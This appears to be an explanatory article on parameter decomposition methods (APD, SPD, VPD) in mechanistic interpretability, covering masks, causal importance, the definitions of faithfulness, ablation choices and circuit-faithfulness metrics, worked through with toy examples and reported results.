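# Faithfulness requirements for decomposing neural networks into masked components

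## Components, masks and what it means to stay faithful

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Parameter decomposition splits these numbers into many components, in the hope that each carries out one small part of the network's computation. If so, most components should be unnecessary for any given input. To learn how a language model closes a bracket, for example, a researcher could set aside the components the model doesn't need for that task and study the few that remain.

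A network with pieces cut out is worth studying only if it still computes what the original computes, and in the same way. Researchers call a decomposition that meets this condition faithful. They have tested for faithfulness in several ways, which can give different results on the same decomposition.

Most of the vocabulary comes from three successive methods. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) and tried it on toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which is more stable and needs less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The work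 began at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and continued at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

### What a weight matrix does

A neural network represents information as lists of numbers called activations. A weight matrix W turns one list, x, into another, y = Wx. Each entry of y is a weighted sum of the entries of x, with the weights given by one row of W. A language model does this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, applies nonlinear steps to the results, and repeats the process layer by layer until it produces a probability for each possible next token.

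The simplest matrix that does anything at all has rank one. It is the product of a column vector U and a row vector V^T, and it acts on an input in two stages. The product V^T x gives a single number, which measures how far x points along V. Multiplying U by that number gives the output. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe V as the direction that a component reads and U as the direction that it writes. SPD and VPD approximate each weight matrix by a sum of many such pieces, called subcomponents:

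W ≈ Σ U_c V_c^T

A small example shows how the subcomponents that matter can depend on the input, even though the matrix is fixed. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). W is the sum of three subcomponents, with U and V both equal to (1, 0) in the first, (0, 1) in the second and (1, 1) in the third. On the input x = (1, −1), the third subcomponent has V^T x = 1 − 1 = 0, so deleting it leaves the output y = (1, −1) unchanged. On the input x = (1, 0), the third subcomponent contributes (1, 1) to the output (2, 1), and the second contributes nothing.

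The example deliberately uses three subcomponents for a matrix with only two rows and two columns. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. A decomposition with only as many subcomponents as the matrix has rows could not give each overlapping feature its own subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices of their language model into 38,912 subcomponents, or about 1,600 per matrix, while the smaller side of each matrix measures 768. After training, 9,972 of the 38,912 were still in use.

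A subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism can span several. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network's knowledge that the sky is blue. Many neurons in several layers may store it together, yet they argue that one vector in parameter space implements it. Parameter space has one coordinate for each of the network's weights, and a component is a vector in that space. APD trained whole components, each as large as the network, so it needed a lot of memory. SPD and VPD instead train subcomponents, which researchers can group into components afterwards.

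Infinitely many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. The matrix in the example is also the sum of (2, 1)(1, 0)^T and (1, 2)(0, 1)^T. To choose among these sets, researchers look at how the network's output changes when pieces are removed.

### Ablation, masks and causal importance

Removing part of a network, fully or partly, to see whether the output changes is called ablation. For subcomponents, researchers do it with masks. A mask m is a number from 0 to 1 that scales one subcomponent, so that the matrix becomes

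W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_c^T

A mask of 0 removes the subcomponent, a mask of 1 keeps it whole, and a mask of 0.3 scales it to 30 per cent of its strength. One then runs the network with W′ in place of W and compares its output with the original network's. Masks differ from input to input and, in a language model, from token to token, so a single pass through a text can use a different W′ at every position.

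How low a mask may go depends on the subcomponent's causal importance, g, which also ranges from 0 to 1. On a given input, a subcomponent with g = 0 can be removed freely, and one with g = 1 must be left fully intact. Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so SPD and VPD train a separate network to predict it from the original network's activations. This predictor has to take account of context. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) give the example of a sentence that mentions a river bank and a bank manager. The second "bank" probably matters more for what comes next, but SPD's original predictors, which look at each occurrence in isolation, could be forced to give both the same value. Christensen and Smith also caution that the word "causal" is somewhat too strong, because the parts of a network interact and the effect of removing one depends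 on the others.

The link between importance and mask is a single rule:

m = g + (1 − g) r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1

Here g sets the mask's minimum value, and r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g = 0, then m = r, so the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If g = 0.5, then m = 0.5 + 0.5r, so the mask ranges from 0.5 to 1, and r = 0.2 gives m = 0.6. If g = 1, the mask is 1 for any r. An importance of 0.5 is therefore a prediction that the subcomponent can lose up to half its strength without harm, not a 50% chance that it matters. Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD's predictor sorts subcomponents in a largely binary way, into needed and not needed, so intermediate values play a small part.

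A permitted mask is any mask that the rule allows. Each subcomponent has its own r, so one may remove all the unneeded subcomponents, any selection of them, or 40 per cent of one and 90 per cent of another. In the VPD decomposition, an average of 205 subcomponents per token position have a causal importance above zero (this average is called L0). That leaves about 9,800 of the subcomponents in use free to vary. Even if each of these could only be fully on or fully off, the number of combinations at a single position would have more than 2,900 digits.

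### Two requirements with one name

"Faithfulness" covers two requirements. Parameter-faithfulness means that the components must add up to the original network's weights. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the components and their importances should reflect how the network computes. The usual check for this is that the output stays nearly the same under every permitted mask.

Trained subcomponents never add up to W exactly. VPD therefore assigns the discrepancy in each matrix to a remainder,

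Δ = W − Σ U_c V_c^T

so that subcomponents and remainder together equal W by definition. On its own this would be a bookkeeping trick, since the subcomponents could all be empty and Δ could hold the entire network. Bushnaq and colleagues block that escape by fixing the causal importance of Δ at zero on every input. Its mask may take any value from 0 to 1, and the output has to survive the loss of all of it or any fraction of it. They also penalise the size of Δ during training. A remainder, unlike a subcomponent, can have a rank above one, and so it could hide a more complicated computation. APD and SPD have no such remainder. They train the pieces to approximate the weights by minimising the squared difference between W and the sum.

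Mechanistic faithfulness has a compact formal statement. Write f(x | W) for the output of the network on input x with weights W, and W′(r) for the weights after masking with a particular choice of all the r values. Then, for every r,

f(x | W′(r)) ≈ f(x | W)

Either requirement can hold without the other. If the subcomponents sum perfectly to W but the predictor marks all of them as unneeded, the decomposition is parameter-faithful, and yet the permitted masks include deleting every weight that it covers. Conversely, as Braun and colleagues point out, different weights may produce the same behaviour, so a substitute can match the original's outputs while its weights are quite different. (Whether the weight-sum requirement earns its place is itself in dispute; Cao and colleagues leave it out of their own method.)

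"Faithfulness" means different things in different papers. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use "faithfulness loss" for the error in the weight sum, which a decomposition can bring to zero even when its masked outputs are useless. Christensen and Smith follow the same usage. In research on circuits, the word refers to agreement between outputs. A circuit is a small part of a network, such as a few attention heads and the connections between them, that is thought to handle one task. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias and factual gender in language models, calls a circuit faithful if ablating all the connections outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. *MechRL* (2026) applies the same idea to the model's next-token predictions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores faithfulness as the share of the original model's performance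 that the circuit recovers, measured from a baseline in which everything is ablated, so a perfect circuit scores 1.

This is much closer to mechanistic faithfulness than to parameter-faithfulness, but it is weaker than mechanistic faithfulness because it removes everything outside the circuit at once and checks a single result. *GKnow* reports an example of how little such a score can establish. A circuit found for predicting gender from stereotypes scored higher at predicting gender from pronouns than the circuit found for the pronoun task.

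### Why faithful pieces must also be few and simple

A useless solution can satisfy both requirements. If the predictor assigns g = 1 to every subcomponent on every input, the rule permits only masks of 1. If the subcomponents also sum to the weights, the masked network is identical to the original, so every test of its output gives an error of zero. Bushnaq and colleagues noted in the SPD paper that a predictor trained only to keep the outputs close could learn this solution. The decomposition must therefore also be minimal, meaning that each input should need as few components as possible. SPD and VPD enforce this by penalizing every causal importance above zero.

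Minimality leaves a second loophole, which is to treat the whole network as one component. That component sums to the weights, passes every output test with an importance of 1, and satisfies minimality because only one component is ever needed, but the network has not been decomposed. A further requirement, simplicity, is that each component should involve as little computational machinery as possible.

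Braun and colleagues derive both demands from the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of some data is the shortest one. In their idealised accounting, naming one active component out of C takes log₂ C bits, and each unit of its rank adds α bits, where α is a constant the researcher sets. Two rank-one pieces that always act together take 2 log₂ C + 2α bits as separate components and log₂ C + 2α bits as one merged component, so merging them shortens the description. If the two never act on the same input, each use takes log₂ C + α bits when they are separate and log₂ C + 2α bits when they are merged, so the description is shorter if they stay separate. α thus controls how finely the method divides the network. At α = 0, rank adds no bits, so all the components merge and the procedure returns the original network in one piece.

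SPD relies on its restriction to rank one to ensure simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this is not always enough, because two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share a single rank-one matrix. VPD therefore adds a penalty that is heavier for subcomponents that are needed often.

### A pair of components that cancel

Nobody can check every permitted mask, so each test uses only some of them, and the choice matters. The single-ablation test removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together and checks the output once. The average-case test, which SPD uses, draws permitted masks at random and averages the errors. The worst-case test, which VPD adds, uses an optimizer to search for the permitted masks that cause the largest errors.

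Imagine a network whose output on some input is

1 + 3a − 3b

where a and b are the masks of two components that the predictor has marked as unneeded, so that g = 0 for both. With both components whole, a = b = 1 and the output is 1, which is the original's output. A few other settings give the following results.

| a | b | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
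| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The single-ablation test covers only the first row of the table, and its error is 0. In the average-case test, the output misses its target by 3(a − b), so the squared error is 9(a − b)². If a and b are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the mean of (a − b)² is 1/6, so the mean squared error is 1.5. The worst-case test selects one of the last two rows, where the squared error is 9.

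These numbers differ because the two components push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues use the possibility of such a pair to explain why they require more than that the output survive one joint removal. On their criterion both components are causally important, although one can delete the two together without changing the output. The toy case supports this, since raising g for both components multiplies every error by (1 − g)², which reaches zero only at g = 1. At g = 0.5 the average error falls to 0.375 and the worst to 2.25. Marking only one component as needed, which fixes a at 1 and leaves b free, keeps the worst error at 9 and raises the average from 1.5 to 3.

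A researcher who relied on the single-ablation test would conclude that neither component affects the output on this input. But if she later deleted one of them, perhaps to remove unwanted behaviour elsewhere, the output here would jump from 1 to −2 or 4. The result also depends on how the network is divided into components. If a single mask controlled both, so that a always equalled b, the output would be 1 at every setting and all three tests would give zero.

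Squared error suits a single-number output, but a language model outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the masked network's distribution, Q, is from the original network's distribution, P. It is the sum over all tokens of P log(P/Q), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cross-entropy instead compares a network's predictions with real text. It is the average of −log of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. On held-out text, Bushnaq and colleagues measured a cross-entropy of 2.71 for their original model and 2.72 with all its subcomponents whole and the remainder Δ removed.

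A pair of components that cancel each other can give misleading results under these measures, just as under squared error, because the choice of masks causes the problem. That choice depends on whether a faithful decomposition must remain accurate under one removal, most removals, or the worst removal anyone can find.

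## One joint removal: the single-ablation view

Most research on circuits relies on the single-ablation test. On this view, a part of the network explains a behaviour if it is sufficient, meaning it can do the task without the rest of the network.

This view has several advantages. Testing a proposed circuit takes only one extra run of the network per input, and a search that favours small circuits produces explanations short enough to read. Cancelling components, such as the pair in the toy network above, are not an obvious objection to it. The intact network never runs with only one of them present, so an account of how it handles the task can leave both out and still reproduce every output. A researcher who wants to understand a behaviour but not edit the network may reasonably prefer the shorter account.

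### How researchers find a sufficient subset

A network with only 100 parts has more than 10^30 subsets, which is too many to try, but one can instead learn which parts to keep. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network, froze its weights and gave each weight an adjustable probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. At each training step they drew several random on/off masks, ran the masked network on the task of interest and adjusted the probabilities. Training to reduce task errors raised the probabilities of useful weights, while a penalty lowered all the probabilities. They then kept every weight whose probability exceeded 0.5. They avoided fractional masks because rescaling the weights could change the function they were trying to isolate.

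One of their feedforward networks added two separate pairs of numbers. With only the weights selected for the first pair, it scored 100% on that pair and 1% on the other. With only those weights removed, it scored 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second. The selected weights were therefore sufficient for the first sum and largely irrelevant to the second, which suggests that the network had learned addition twice.

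*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) applies learned masks to neurons instead of weights. Training aims to reverse a model's preference between two words, such as a correct and an incorrect verb form, while changing as few neurons as possible. The method jointly learns which neurons to change and what values to give them. Finding neurons that can control a choice differs slightly from finding a subset that can do the whole task.

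*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which searches for a circuit step by step. Researchers represent the network as a graph. Its nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, layers of neurons that process each token separately. Its edges are the flows of information between nodes. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input, ablating one edge at a time. It removes the edge permanently if the output changes by less than a chosen tolerance, and restores it otherwise. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, the usual measure of change is KL divergence. ACDC recovered most of a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand.

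These searches can disagree even though they have the same goal. In the toy network with output 1 + 3a − 3b, ACDC would keep the first component because removing it alone lowers the output from 1 to −2. It would then keep the second because removing that one alone raises the output to 4, unless the tolerance was very loose. A learned mask with a size penalty does best by dropping both, which leaves the output at 1.

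### A current example: weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the search easier by training language models on Python code with most weights forced to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they learned an on/off mask over nodes (here, single neurons and channels) to find the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at 0.15. They fixed each deleted node at its average activation over the training text. At equal loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models.

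The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model uses it to close the string. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test. Deleting the circuit's nodes while keeping everything else severely damaged performance.

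Their best evidence comes from a circuit for counting nested brackets. The model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A circuit found through one joint removal had thus led to a correct prediction about how the unpruned model handles new inputs, which a good score on the removal test could not show by itself.

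Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. However, sparse training makes single weights easier to explain. In general, a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, and sparse training is meant to address this problem. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have individual explanations, which is not true of dense models.

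### What to put in place of an activation

When researchers delete an activation, the next layer still needs a number as input, so they have to choose one. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the activation's average over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its value on another input, drawn at random. Optimal ablation uses whichever constant reduces the model's performance least.

Suppose a network has four equally common inputs. A neuron's activation a is 3 on three of them and 5 on the fourth, and the network's output is (a − 3)². The original output is then 0 on the first three inputs and 4 on the fourth.

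| Replacement | Value used for a | Resulting output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9 | 67 |
| Resampled | 3 or 5 | 0 or 4 | 6 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 0.25 | 3.56 |
| Optimal constant | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Every method removes all information about which input the network received, yet the errors differ by a factor of more than 20. Zero ablation does so badly because this neuron never takes a value near zero. If the network had stored the same information as 0 and 2 and squared that value, the error under zero ablation would have been 4, and the other three errors would have been the same.

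In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information the network needed, and spoofing, which is the harm done by the replacement value. The replacement may make the network treat the input as a different one, or produce a combination of activations that never arose in training. They argue that a measure of importance should capture deletion and as little spoofing as possible, which favours the optimal constant, the one with the lowest expected error. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because its expected error is an average of the expected errors of constants and cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

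One comparison of the methods used indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task in circuit research. After a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom reached the office, Tom handed a letter to", the model should predict "Anna". For the median component of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, optimal ablation caused 11% as much error as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this account, most of the damage measured with the older methods is spoofing. Among circuits with 1,000 edges, the best one under optimal ablation had an error 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

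The optimal constant isn't a neutral baseline either. Researchers fit it to prompts from the task, so it can preserve anything those prompts have in common. On IOI, it could keep a signal that the next word should be a name. A low error would then show that the circuit can choose the right name when the rest of the network supplies that signal.

### One circuit, many scores

To test how much these choices can alter a published result, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand in GPT-2 small. The circuit's faithfulness score is its logit difference between the right and wrong names, divided by the full model's difference. Logits are the raw numbers a model assigns to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. A score of 100% means the circuit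 favours the right name exactly as strongly as the full model does.

Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. They had replaced nodes outside the circuit with means, and had treated a node as part of the circuit only at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues varied these details:

- Removing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Replacing a node changes the input to everything downstream of it, while replacing an edge affects only one connection. With edges removed and token positions respected, which best matches the original hypothesis, the median was well above 100%.
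- Resampled values gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing the positions named in the circuit, also lowered the score.

Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave a substantially higher result than dividing one average by the other. Even with a fixed method, percentages for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst cases as well.

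Miller and colleagues tested whether the score is unstable only because the true IOI circuit is unknown. They used Tracr models, tiny transformers that researchers compile from a known program instead of training. One of these models calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. It has an edge that carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information, so the edge can be removed, but zero ablation destroys it, so the edge has to stay. The original evaluation of ACDC searched with resampling but compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, and the search appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, ACDC and two rival methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

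They conclude that the choice of replacement helps define the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that decide a name comes next, and mean ablation suits one who takes that decision for granted. This seems right, and it leaves a weaker version of the single-ablation view, in which a circuit can be sufficient given a stated background. A score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing that background.

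### Consistent or specific, but not both

A circuit could pass such a test and still reveal little about its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of the task, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than others.

They studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they formed a circuit from the 10% of units with the highest estimated influence on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the units in at least half of these individual circuits. They then zero-ablated the task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They repeated the procedure with two methods of estimating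 influence, EAP-IG and RelP, and at two scales, using either whole attention heads and MLP blocks or single neurons as units.

In the table, reuse is the median share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap, in percentage points, is the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit minus the average lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Units | Estimate | Reuse | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
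|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The large units are consistent across examples but barely specific to a task. On most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and make-up, so these parts do matter, but they matter for nearly every task. In one Llama model, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but very few of their neurons recur across examples.

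The last column comes from a rerun in which Li and Subramani replaced the ablated activations with means, and the pattern held. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two replacement methods correlated at 0.97 for the large units and at least 0.80 for neurons. So the choice of replacement value doesn't explain this result, even though it changed the IOI score so much. The method used to estimate influence matters more. For the same task, the large-unit circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

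These results don't refute the claim that a circuit is sufficient, because Li and Subramani removed the circuits and kept the rest, and they fixed the size of each example's circuit in advance instead of pruning to the smallest one that works. But the results weaken the inference from "this part is enough" to "this part explains how the model does the task". Li and Subramani suggest that a circuit might be better understood as varying from input to input. Parameter decomposition already works this way, since it assigns causal importances separately at every token.

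### Do weight masks avoid the choice?

Decomposing weights appears to remove the need to choose a replacement value, such as an average or a substitute input, because a mask scales a piece of a weight matrix. The single-ablation test is also easy to apply to weight decompositions. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept every subcomponent with a causal importance above zero at full strength and removed all the others together, the model's cross-entropy was 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original.

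The advantage is smaller than it looks because deleting a subcomponent is zero ablation along a learned direction. A masked subcomponent contributes m U (V^T x) to the output of its matrix, so setting the mask m to 0 has the same effect as setting the activation V^T x to 0.

Suppose one component supplies the whole activation of the neuron from the earlier example, which is either 3 or 5. On the three common inputs, scaling the component by m changes the output from 0 to 9(1 − m)², so it must be kept whole even though the activation has its usual value there. If the decomposition instead splits the activation into a constant 3 and a second piece worth 0 or 2, the second piece contributes nothing on the common inputs and can be removed, but the constant is still necessary on every input. Weight masks therefore count constant background as part of the computation, as zero ablation does in the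 Tracr case. This is defensible because the network does use those weights, and learned components can at least separate the background from what varies.

Partial masks can reveal effects that full removal misses. Suppose the output is 1 + 4m(1 − m), where m is a component's mask value. The output is 1 when the component is either intact or fully removed, but 2 when it is at half strength, so a test at m = 0 alone would miss the change. Csordás and colleagues had good reason to avoid fractional masks, because their method would have settled on whichever fractions worked best. SPD and VPD instead require the output to be preserved across a range of fractions, so one favorable fraction is not enough. However, these masks only scale a component's contribution between its full value and zero, and never replace it with its average or its value on another input.

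## Random partial removals: the average-case view

If a component plays no part in processing an input, one should be able to remove all of it, 40 per cent of it, or several such components together without changing the network's output. The average-case test checks this on a random sample of such removals.

Researchers used random interventions to test explanations before parameter decomposition existed. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations one can replace without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose a small network judges whether a string of brackets is balanced, and a researcher believes that one part of it only checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match. That part's activation on "(())" should be interchangeable with its activation on "()()", or on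 "))((", which is unbalanced but has matching counts. The researcher draws replacements like these at random and checks whether the network's answers stay the same. If they change, the part carries information that the hypothesis left out. Redwood Research applied the method to a bracket classifier and to how a small language model performs induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text.

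In causal scrubbing, the researcher has to supply the hypothesis, including how it divides the network into parts. Parameter decomposition has to find the parts itself, so it needs a test that it can apply to millions of candidate explanations during training.

### Why partial removals and combinations matter

The components in the cancelling pair can be removed together but not separately. The reverse happens when two components can each do the same job. Suppose the output is the larger of their masks, a and b. Removing either component leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither was needed. If every combination has to work, at least one of the components must have a causal importance of 1. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues mention a related complication, self-repair, in which a network still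 produces its output after losing a component that it normally uses.

Partial removal guards against a different failure, which Braun and colleagues describe in the APD paper. A decomposition could be built from several specialist networks, each of which does one of the original network's tasks in its own way. Each specialist's weights would be one component, and a leftover component would equal the original weights minus all the specialists' weights. The components would sum exactly to the original weights, and a single specialist would be enough for each task, but the specialists might have nothing to do with how the original network works.

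A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies its input x by 2 and then by 3, so its output is 6x. A specialist with weights 6 and 1 also outputs 6x, and the leftover component is then −4 and 2. If a mask m scales the leftover component, the output is

(6 − 4m)(1 + 2m)x = (6 + 8m − 8m²)x

The output is 6x at m = 1 and at m = 0, so the decomposition passes the single-ablation test, but at m = 0.5 the output is 8x. With m drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean squared error is about 2.1x², so the average-case test detects the substitute.

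Braun and colleagues therefore define an inactive component strictly. The output must stay approximately the same at every point on every path that starts with all components at full strength and ends with only the active ones. Along each path, inactive components may shrink at different rates but may never grow back. Because the rates can differ, every possible combination of partial removals lies on at least one path, so the definition covers them all.

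### APD: a strict definition with a looser check

APD doesn't train on these paths directly. It first estimates how much each component matters on an input, using gradient attributions. A gradient records how quickly the output changes as one adjusts each weight. For a network with one output, the attribution of component P is

A = |Σ (∂f/∂θ) P|

where f is the output and the sum runs over all the weights θ. With several outputs, APD takes the root mean square. The calculation needs one forward run of the network and one backward pass for each output.

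APD then keeps only the k components with the highest attributions, adds them together and runs the network with the resulting weights. Training adjusts these components to bring the output closer to the original network's. In practice, APD selects the components across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others. Two further losses make the components sum to the original weights and keep each one simple.

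The two-weight network shows how much looser this is than the definition. At the original weights, the gradient is 3x for the first weight and 2x for the second. For positive x, the specialist's attribution is 20x and the leftover component's is 8x. With k = 1, APD keeps only the specialist and gets the correct output, 6x, and the weight-sum loss is also zero. The value between the two multiplications could expose the substitute, because it is 2x in the original network and 6x in the specialist. Braun and colleagues trained APD to match some hidden activations in certain experiments for this kind of reason. But they don't recommend matching all of them, because theories of superposition predict that unused components add noise to hidden activations, which the network later filters out.

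After training, one experiment repeatedly removed a random half of the components from a network that computes 100 functions. The output usually changed only slightly when the components for the active inputs were kept, but the error rose sharply when those were removed too. Some components also helped compute a second function, so removing them caused large errors whenever that function's input was active.

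Besides using a lot of memory, APD required researchers to guess k in advance. Gradients can also be poor estimates of the effect of removing a component completely, because they measure the effect of a tiny change. For example, an attention head may attend to one token so strongly that a small adjustment has almost no effect, even though deleting a component would redirect its attention entirely.

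### SPD: random masks during training

Bushnaq and colleagues first used an early version of SPD's random-mask loss only to check finished decompositions. They credit Stefan Heimersheim with suggesting that they train on it.

SPD replaces attributions and the fixed k with a learned causal importance function. Each subcomponent has its own small neural network, with 16 hidden neurons in most experiments. The network's only input is V^T a, where a is the list of activations entering the weight matrix. SPD clips the network's output to between 0 and 1, so a causal importance can be exactly 0 or 1.

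For each subcomponent and input, SPD then draws r uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets the mask to m = g + (1 − g)r, so the mask is uniform between g and 1. With r fixed at 0.25, raising g by 0.01 would raise the mask by 0.0075. SPD can therefore calculate how a change in g would affect the output error and use this to train the importance function.

The training objective combines four losses:

- The weight-sum loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights, as in APD.
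- The all-matrix loss is the output error when random masks apply to every weight matrix at once.
- The one-matrix loss is the average output error when random masks apply to a single matrix at a time.
- The importance penalty is the sum of g^p over all subcomponents, where p was 1 or 2 in the experiments.

A researcher sets a coefficient for each loss except the weight-sum loss. The all-matrix loss is noisy because it scales every subcomponent by a random amount in the same run. The one-matrix loss gives a clearer signal about each matrix, and it should not change the best solution much, since leaving the other matrices whole is also a permitted choice of masks. (Christensen and Smith added a further loss in their work on transformers.)

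One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of inputs, run the original network on them, and record its outputs and the activations entering each matrix.
2. Compute the weight-sum loss.
3. Feed each subcomponent's V^T a into its importance network to obtain g, and compute the importance penalty.
4. Draw a fresh r for every subcomponent on every input, and calculate the masks.
5. Run the network with all its matrices masked, and compare the outputs with the recorded ones.
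6. Run it again once for each matrix, masking only that matrix, and average the output errors.
7. Add the four losses, and adjust the subcomponents and the importance networks to reduce the total.

Training can draw several sets of masks per step, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that one was enough. Over many steps, it still covers a wide range of masks.

The importance penalty pulls every g towards 0, while the output losses push up any g that is too low. The cancelling pair shows where they balance. Its mean squared error is 1.5(1 − g)² when both components have importance g. With p = 1 and a penalty coefficient β, SPD would minimise

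1.5(1 − g)² + 2βg

The minimum is at g = 1 − 2β/3 for β below 1.5. A coefficient of 0.003 gives g = 0.998, and one of 0.3 gives g = 0.8. At 1.5 or above, g falls to 0 and SPD would mark both components as unneeded, despite the error. The coefficient therefore partly determines what counts as important. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a slight reduction does little harm, since an importance of 0.95 allows at most 5 per cent of a subcomponent to be removed.

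### Recovering known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy networks whose mechanisms they mostly knew in advance. The simplest compresses 5 input features into 2 dimensions and then reconstructs them. A larger version compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions. Few features are active at once, and each uses its own column of the weight matrix W, so the correct decomposition has one subcomponent per column. In the smaller network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five matched the five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

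They also inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of each network. This tests for feature splitting, in which a method finds ever finer pieces as researchers allow it more. An identity matrix acts on the whole space in the same way for every input, so it should need only as many rank-one pieces as it has dimensions. SPD found 2 pieces in the smaller network and 10 in the larger one, as expected. APD failed to recover the mechanisms of these networks. Bushnaq and colleagues take SPD's result as evidence that it resists feature splitting, though a critic has objected that the weight-sum loss prevents any real decomposition of such matrices.

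The table compares the learned pieces with the true columns of W. Direction is the average cosine similarity, and length is the average ratio of the learned length to the true length. Both would be 1 in a perfect match.

| Network | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
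| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions but made the pieces about 7 to 11 per cent too short. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to APD's simplicity loss, which penalises large weights and so works against the requirement that the pieces sum to the original. SPD penalises causal importance instead of weight size.

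Another network computes 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. It has only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share them. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function, which used nearly the same neurons with nearly the same weights as the original. It split the matrix leading out of the neurons into 50 subcomponents that were active together, in effect a single large component. APD had divided the same matrix into roughly 100 separate pieces.

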